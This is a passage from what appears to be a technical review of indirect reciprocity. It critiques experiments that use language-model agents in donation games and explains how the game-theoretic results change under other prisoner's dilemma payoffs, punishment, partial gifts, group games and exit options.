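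Testing a single value of b/c cannot show that agents respond to the payoffs. Vallinder and Hughes also tried multipliers of 1.5 and 3 and found the same pattern for each model. Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor, and helping generally rose with it, especially in reasoning models. But at b/c = 5, any discount factor above 0.2 meets their condition for helping to be an equilibrium, γ ≥ c/b, so most values fall on the same side of the threshold. At b/c = 1.25 the threshold is 0.8, so helping is an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.7. An agent that weighs the incentives should behave differently in the two cases.

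In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, roles alternated, so each agent had only six possible partners and must have met each of them twice on average over 12 rounds, although the paper states that no agent ever met a former partner. The repeat meetings probably had little effect, because the donor's prompt contained no memory of its own earlier encounters. In a design that gives agents such a memory, as Zhu and colleagues' does, repeat meetings would make direct reciprocity possible.

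No part of the prompt can reveal when the game ends. Even agents that do not know the number of rounds may plan for the end. One tenth-generation Claude strategy raised all donations "in the final 14% of rounds", although the agent could not know when these would begin.

For agents that read text, removing the reputation information also shortens the prompt and removes the hint that reputations matter. A further control avoids this by showing each donor the record of a randomly chosen other player, so the prompt looks the same but gives no information about the recipient. Any help donors still give has a cause other than the recipient's reputation.

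Twelve copies of one model also have the same habits and tend to judge the same act alike, so they agree about reputations more easily than a mixed group would. Because they are not independent participants, each run counts as one observation, and both experiments with language models as players had five runs per model. Vallinder and Hughes name the lack of mixed populations as a limitation, since agents from different companies will probably meet in practice.

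Results for individual models go out of date quickly. The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and all of them are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Even within the study by Pires and colleagues, two models from the same family, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed very different norms. A new study should therefore include at least one of the older models with the original prompts, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the design.

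## Checking whether a result survives other payoffs

Many studies of cooperation use a prisoner's dilemma in which two players choose at the same time, so it matters whether a result about donors and recipients also applies there. Lin and colleagues argue that two simultaneous donations make a prisoner's dilemma, so any stability result for the donation game "transfers to the corresponding symmetric matrix game". This is right for the matrix game with payoffs b − c, b, −c and 0, and for versions that differ from it only in scale or by a constant, but most prisoner's dilemmas are not donation games.

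A quick test is to add up the four payoffs in pairs. The game is additive only if T + S = R + P. The best-known payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, fail, because 5 + 0 is not 3 + 1. On the scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, they give

- g = (T − R)/(R − P) = 2/2 = 1
- l = (P − S)/(R − P) = 1/2 = 0.5

With T = 4 instead of 5, the payoffs would be those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for everybody. The whole difference is one extra point for exploiting a cooperator:

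| What the partner does | Gain from defecting at 4, 3, 1, 0 | Gain from defecting at 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| defects | 1 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues ran their learner on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 to confirm that the method extends to the prisoner's dilemma. Against two opponents who judged sternly, it earned 3.62 points per round over ten runs, more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, because it sometimes defected against partners in good standing. The test shows that the method runs on these payoffs, but not whether a norm that is stable in the donation game remains stable under them.

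If anything, the result suggests the opposite. A player who cheats once gains 2 points, and loses 3 if her next partner defects while she cooperates to clear her name. Cheating therefore raises her expected payoff unless it leads to this punishment with a probability above two thirds. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is only 1 point, and the threshold falls to one third.

### Why the partner's likely choice matters

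In the donation game, refusing saves c whoever the recipient is. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. Economists call the actions strategic complements when l > g, so that a player gains less by defecting if the partner cooperates, and strategic substitutes when g > l. The first case is also called "defensive" or "supermodular", and the second "offensive" or "submodular".

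Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give the example of animals that mob a predator. Joining in is always risky, but much less so when others join, so mobbing is a case of complements. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are instead a case of substitutes.

The distinction changes what a first-order rule can do. Under such a rule, defecting reduces a player's future payoff by the same amount, D, whoever the partner is. She cooperates when D exceeds the immediate gain from defecting, which is g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

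- **Complements.** With g = 1, l = 3 and D = 2, she cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, and strictly prefers to do both.
- **Additive payoffs.** The gain is the same in both cases, so she either treats everyone alike or is exactly indifferent, as under generous scoring.
- **Substitutes.** With g = 1, l = 0.5 and D = 0.75, she defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, the reverse of what the norm requires.

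The best-known objection to image scoring, that a selfish donor has no reason to look at the recipient's score, therefore depends partly on the payoffs.

### What a record of the partner's own acts can support

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, turned this into a theorem. Their players meet at random in a very large population, and each sees only the partner's record, which depends on the partner's own past acts. If g ≥ l, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by doing anything else. The proof is short:

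1. When two players with the same record meet, they do the same thing.
2. If they cooperate, each prefers cooperating with a cooperator. The gain from defecting against a defector is no larger, so each would also cooperate with a defector. Players with that record cooperate with everyone.
3. If they defect, the same argument in reverse shows that players with that record defect against everyone.
4. Nobody's behaviour then depends on the partner's record, so a good record brings nothing and everyone defects.

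When l > g, cooperation becomes possible, but not always. Clark and colleagues also require that two partners never settle on an outcome when another stable one would be better for both. Players live long and errors are rare. Nearly everyone can then cooperate if either

- g < 1, or
- l > g + g²

If neither holds and records contain any errors, everyone defects. When g is just below 1, an l just above 1 is enough, but at g = 1 the required l jumps to 2.

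The jump comes from players who cooperate even with defectors. Refusing anyone with too bad a record is enough when g < 1, but when g ≥ 1 this strategy leaves too many players with bad records. Clark and colleagues therefore have players who are one step from becoming permanent defectors cooperate with everyone. This protects their records, so fewer of them become permanent defectors and the others have fewer defectors to refuse. But a defector earns 1 + g from each of these players, so their share must stay below 1/(1 + g), or newcomers would do better to defect all their lives.

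The 2019 paper had studied a simpler strategy. A player's record counts her defections, and two players cooperate only if both counts are below a limit K. The limit has to be high enough to absorb errors and low enough that players with clean records cannot defect for long at no cost. A player one step below the limit must also prefer to defect against a partner with a bad record, which is why l has to be large. This works if and only if

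g < l/(1 + l)

Even then, the share of cooperators reaches only l/(1 + l) when lives are long and errors are rare. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, that share is about 71%. The donation game can never meet the condition, because g = l.

Both papers build on Takahashi's *Community Enforcement when Players Observe Partners' Past Play* (2010), in which players see all of a partner's past actions but nothing about the partner's partners. Takahashi found efficient equilibria for every g and l. When g > l, however, these equilibria rely on players who are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting to choose according to the partner's record. Without such indifference, only defection remains, as in the theorem above.

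Heller and Mohlin show that a few players committed to a fixed behaviour, whatever it earns them, are enough to upset that indifference. Each player sees a random sample of k acts from the partner's past, and because some players are committed, a partner seen to defect is more likely to defect again.

If g > l, the gain from defecting is largest against partners who are likely to cooperate, so ordinary players defect most often against those with the best records. A player who always defects then receives at least as much cooperation as anyone else without ever cooperating, so universal defection is the only equilibrium, however many of a partner's past acts players see. The proof assumes that players react only to the acts they see. When strategies can also depend on a player's own history, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.

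If l > g and players see at least two acts, full cooperation can persist, and essentially one pattern of behaviour supports it. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate. Some must defect because players could otherwise cheat occasionally at almost no risk. But if everyone defected after seeing one defection, each defection would appear in several partners' samples and cause more than one new defection, and cooperation would break down.

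Heller and Mohlin work this out for g = 1, l = 3 and samples of two acts, with committed players who choose at random:

1. A partner with one visible defection defects with probability 1/6. Defecting against him gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3.
2. An act turns up in two later partners' samples on average. If a share s of players punish a single defection, the defection costs 2 × s × 4, since being defected against while cooperating brings −3 instead of 1.
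3. The two are equal when s = 1/6.

One player in six defects after seeing a single defection, and the rest wait for a second. When players see only one act, g must also be less than 1, because a player who always defects then meets some partners who forgive her every time.

The three approaches disagree about some games. The table shows whether cooperation can persist when players see only the partner's own acts.

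| Game | g | l | Counting defections up to a limit | Any strict equilibrium (2021 theorem) | Samples, with a few committed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no | no | no |
| Donation game, b/c = 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | yes, but not evolutionarily stable |
| Weak complements | 0.5 | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Stronger complements | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes, for 71% | yes | yes |
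| High temptation, strong complements | 1 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Higher temptation | 2 | 4 | no | no | yes |

The last row differs because Heller and Mohlin's players are completely patient and may be indifferent after seeing a single defection. The strict equilibria of Clark and colleagues rule out such indifference.

### The exceptional case g = l

The donation game is exactly on the border between these regions. Heller and Mohlin find that many strategies support full cooperation as an equilibrium there, because a player's gain from defecting is the same whatever she has seen. But none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Universal defection is the only stable outcome when players see only samples of the partner's own acts.

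Dilmé found another peculiarity of the border, first in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2014) and then in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies* (2016). His game is the one-way donation game with no reputations at all. Players know only what happened in their own encounters and cannot recognise each other, yet help can persist even when some players never help. A player who has just been a recipient treats the next recipient as the last donor treated him. One refusal then neither spreads explosively nor disappears at once, so it has some chance of coming back to the player who started it. With N players and a discount factor δ, this works if and only if

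N ≤ (b − c)δ/(2c(1 − δ)) + 1

With b = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 1/(1 − δ), so the group can be as large as the average number of rounds. A continuation probability of 0.95 allows up to 20 players, which is more than most laboratory groups have. A few players who always refuse to donate would destroy the contagious equilibria described earlier, but here they only lower the maximum group size.

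The mechanism depends on additive payoffs. A donor who has been refused does not know whether he met a habitual refuser or someone passing on an earlier refusal, and when the cost of helping is constant, he doesn't need to know. When Dilmé extends the model to trade, where both sides choose, trust survives only if payoffs are separable, which is the same property as additivity. A donation experiment can therefore produce stable help for reasons that would no longer hold with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and only the control condition without reputations can reveal this.

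### Results that hold in every prisoner's dilemma

Rules based on the partner as well as the player are much less sensitive to g and l. Suppose everyone agrees on each player's standing, follows simple standing or stern judging, and expects another round with probability δ. Two players in good standing cooperate. When a good player meets a bad one, the good player defects and stays in good standing, while the bad player cooperates to regain good standing.

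1. Ann is good and meets Bob, who is also good. If she defects, she gains g and becomes bad.
2. Her next partner defects against her. She cooperates to clear her name and gets −l instead of 1, a loss of 1 + l.
3. She has a reason to cooperate with Bob if δ(1 + l) > g.
4. In step 2 she could defect as well. That would save her l, but she would still be bad in the following round and lose 1 + l there. She has a reason to apologise if δ(1 + l) > l.

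The norm is therefore stable if

δ > max(g, l)/(1 + l)

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, g is below 1 + l, so players who are patient enough can always meet the condition. In the donation game, the condition reduces to δ > c/b. The minimum δ is 2/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 1/3 with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Nowak's rule q > c/b survives in the same way. If reputations reveal who always defects, a rare defector earns 1 + g from the share 1 − q of partners who don't know him, while everyone else earns 1. Cooperators therefore resist invasion if q > g/(1 + g). This threshold equals c/b in the donation game and one half with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

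Observers do not need to know the partner's reputation if they can see what the partner did in the same encounter. Clark and colleagues (2021) prove that records of both players' actions can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma when lives are long and errors rare. In one of their constructions, good players cooperate with each other, and both players defect if either is in bad standing. A good player loses her good standing if one player cooperates and the other defects. A justified refusal is recorded as mutual defection, so the refuser keeps her good standing.

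They call these records "second-order", but elsewhere in the indirect reciprocity literature a second-order rule is one that uses the recipient's reputation. The difference is decisive in the one-way donation game because the recipient makes no choice. A record of the encounter contains only what the donor did, with no act by the recipient that could justify a refusal, so observers have to know the recipient's label to judge one.

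The records also stop working if one player can move first. A player in bad standing could cooperate before her partner chooses. The partner's record depends only on what the two of them do, so he would do best to treat her like anyone else.

Whether full cooperation can persist also depends on what players observe of past encounters. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of sample, again with a few committed players and at least two encounters per sample. The table shows the results.

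| Payoffs | Example (g, l) | Partner's own acts | Only whether both cooperated | Both players' acts | Partner's acts towards cooperators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l > g, g < (l + 1)/2 | 0.5, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| g > l, g < (l + 1)/2 | 0.5, 0.25 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| l > g, g > (l + 1)/2 | 2.5, 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| g > l, g > (l + 1)/2 | 1, 0.5 | no | no | no | yes |

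The familiar payoffs fall in the last row, where only the last kind of sample works. That sample leaves out what a player did to partners who defected, so nobody loses by refusing a defector. A platform could do something similar by deleting a trader's rating for any deal in which the other side cheated.

The two failures with samples of both players' acts contrast with the result of Clark and colleagues, who support cooperation in every game with records of this kind. In their equilibrium, a player in bad standing always defects, so defecting against him looks justified. In Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium, a player with one bad mark usually still cooperates, so anyone who defects against him looks like a cheat.

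### When the record blames the victim too

Records that show only whether both players cooperated arise, for example, when two traders accuse each other. Outsiders can tell only that the deal went wrong, so the victim's record suffers along with the cheat's. Heller and Mohlin call games with g < (l + 1)/2 "mild" and find that only these can sustain cooperation under such records. For the donation game, put g = l = c/(b − c) into the condition:

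c/(b − c) < ½ × (c/(b − c) + 1) = ½ × b/(b − c)

Multiplying by 2(b − c) gives 2c < b, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Clark and colleagues (2021) also use the word "mild", but for g < 1, which is equivalent to 2c < b in the donation game.

The reason is easier to see in terms of b and c. Let p be the average number of later refusals a player receives because of one bad mark.

1. Refusing saves c and costs the refuser pb, so p must be at least c/b to deter her.
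2. Each refusal puts a mark on two people, so it causes 2p further refusals. If 2p is more than 1, refusals multiply until hardly anyone helps.
3. Both can hold only if c/b < 1/2.

With b = 3 and c = 1, any p between 1/3 and 1/2 works. If b falls to 1.5, no value of p works, although simple standing with a shared record of who refused whom would still work.

The condition b > 2c also applies to Murase and Hilbe's norms that restore a bad player's good reputation after someone refuses to help her. A study in which recipients' labels change should therefore include b/c ratios above and below 2.

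### Letting donors punish

Suppose a donor can help, refuse, or give up α to make the recipient lose β. Under a first-order rule, each option still gives her the same payoff whoever the recipient is, so even with the third option she has no strict reason to treat good and bad recipients differently.

Under a second-order rule, observers can demand that donors punish bad recipients and give a bad label to those who merely refuse. If donors can read a recipient's label with probability q and otherwise help without blame, a good label is worth q(b + β) instead of qb. Donors then have a reason both to help and to punish if

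q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α

With b = 3 and c = 1, withholding help works only if q exceeds 1/3. With α = 1 and β = 3, punishment lowers this threshold to 1/6.

When labels are easy to read, punishment only lowers payoffs. Suppose q = 1 and 2% of players have bad labels by mistake. The two players in an encounter then earn a combined average of 1.96 if donors withhold help from bad recipients, and 1.88 if donors punish them. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, searched all norms that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. They found that punishment usually lowers the population's average payoff and is the efficient choice only in a small range of conditions.

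At q = 0.25 the comparison reverses. Withholding help no longer deters anyone, so without punishment everyone refuses to help and the total is 0. With punishment the total is about 1.97, because donors seldom recognise the few bad recipients. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* also finds that punishment widens the range of conditions for cooperation when donors do not read labels. A study of punishment therefore has to state how often donors know whom they are facing, because that could determine whether punishment raises or lowers the total.

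### Letting donors choose how much to give

Lin and colleagues let donors give any amount x between 0 and 1, which costs cx and brings the recipient bx. Both are linear in x, so the ratio of benefit to cost is b/c for every gift. If observers give a good label to anyone who gives at least half, donors give exactly half. The observers' standard determines the size of the gift, but the condition for giving at all is still b > c.

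This separation disappears if observers' approval rises smoothly with the gift, as it does in the version of stern judging that Lin and colleagues gave their learner's opponents. When the recipient has a perfect reputation, that rule gives the donor a rating of 0.50 for a gift of 0.5, 0.88 for 0.7 and 0.99 for 1, so the last part of the gift raises the rating very little. If a full point of reputation is worth b, the donor's best gift is about 0.96 at b/c = 10, 0.83 at 3 and 0.75 at 1.5. Average gifts below 1 may then reflect the shape of the rating rule rather than some players failing to cooperate.

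Curved benefits change the result more. Suppose a donor who gives a fraction x of a full gift provides a benefit of b√x, so the first part does the most good, as when a hungry person gets a meal. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, a full gift has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, while half a gift brings a benefit of 1.06 at a cost of 0.5, a ratio of 2.1. Simple standing needs a ratio of 1.54 when all three kinds of error occur at a rate of 10%. Helping would therefore fail under these conditions in a model that allows only full gifts or none, although people could sustain half gifts.

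### Groups of more than two

In the linear public goods game, n players can each pay c into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by r and shares equally. A contributor gets rc/n of her own money back, so contributing costs her c(1 − r/n) and brings the others rc(n − 1)/n in total. Neither amount depends on what the others do. The payoffs are additive, and the game is equivalent to a donation game with

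b/c = r(n − 1)/(n − r)

Two players with r = 1.5 and four players with r = 2 both have a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. The condition b > c becomes r > 1, so the stability results for public labels carry over. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* shows this with its 128 successful rules.

Labeling errors do more damage in groups than in pairs, because a contributor cannot exclude one bad member from the pool and has to withhold from everybody. If 2% of players are labeled bad, 96% of pairs contain only players labeled good, but only 90% of groups of five, 82% of groups of ten and 67% of groups of twenty do. A norm that works well for pairs can therefore lose a third of the possible gains in a large group, even if everyone follows it.

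Many group tasks are not linear, so g and l matter again. Clark and colleagues (2019) find that records of players' own acts can sustain contributions if those contributions are strong enough complements, as when a predator leaves only if many animals mob it. In that case, players contribute when everyone else in the group has a good record. If instead each contribution makes the next one less useful, nobody contributes in the only strict equilibrium.

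### Letting players walk away

Clark and colleagues (2021) add an exit option to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player leaves, both get a fixed payoff lower than the one for mutual cooperation. Records of the partner's own acts can then support cooperation at every g and l. Players do not gain by leaving a cooperator, so observers can ignore exits and penalise only defections. This lets players leave a defector without harming their own records.

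The one-way donation game has no separate option to walk away, because walking away and refusing lead to the same payoffs. Observers who excused walking away would therefore excuse every refusal. The simulations in which donors could pass over recipients avoided this problem because donors still had to act towards somebody.

Cooperation is even easier to sustain in markets where only one side can cheat. If buyers want to deal only with sellers who deliver, a buyer who turns away a bad seller is acting in her own immediate interest, so nobody has to excuse her refusal. Clark and colleagues show that a simple count of the seller's past failures is enough.

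### Which results depend on the payoffs

The table sorts the main results by the feature of the donation game they depend on. "Neither" means that the result also holds in other prisoner's dilemmas, with the condition in the last column.

| Result in the donation game | Depends on | In other games |
|---|---|---|
| Universal refusal is stable | neither | holds for every g and l |
| With public labels, simple standing and stern judging are stable if δ > c/b | neither | δ > max(g, l)/(1 + l) |
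| Discriminators resist rare defectors if q > c/b, when reputations reveal who defects | neither | q > g/(1 + g) |
| Records that blame both sides need b > 2c | neither | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Private opinions under stern judging become random | neither | the calculation uses no payoffs |
| The ratio b/c alone decides whether a norm is stable | additive payoffs | g and l both matter |
| First-order rules give no strict reason to discriminate | additive payoffs | they can if l is sufficiently above g; if g > l, they reward the wrong choice |
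| Generous scoring makes all strategies equally good | additive payoffs | one forgiveness rate cannot offset both g and l |
| Help can persist without reputations despite some players who never help | additive payoffs | known only for g = l |
| In public goods games with public labels, r > 1 is enough | additive payoffs | the gain from withholding depends on how many others contribute |
| Observers need the recipient's label to excuse a refusal | one-sidedness | the partner's act in the same encounter can be enough |
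| Walking away is no different from refusing | one-sidedness | an exit option makes first-order records sufficient |
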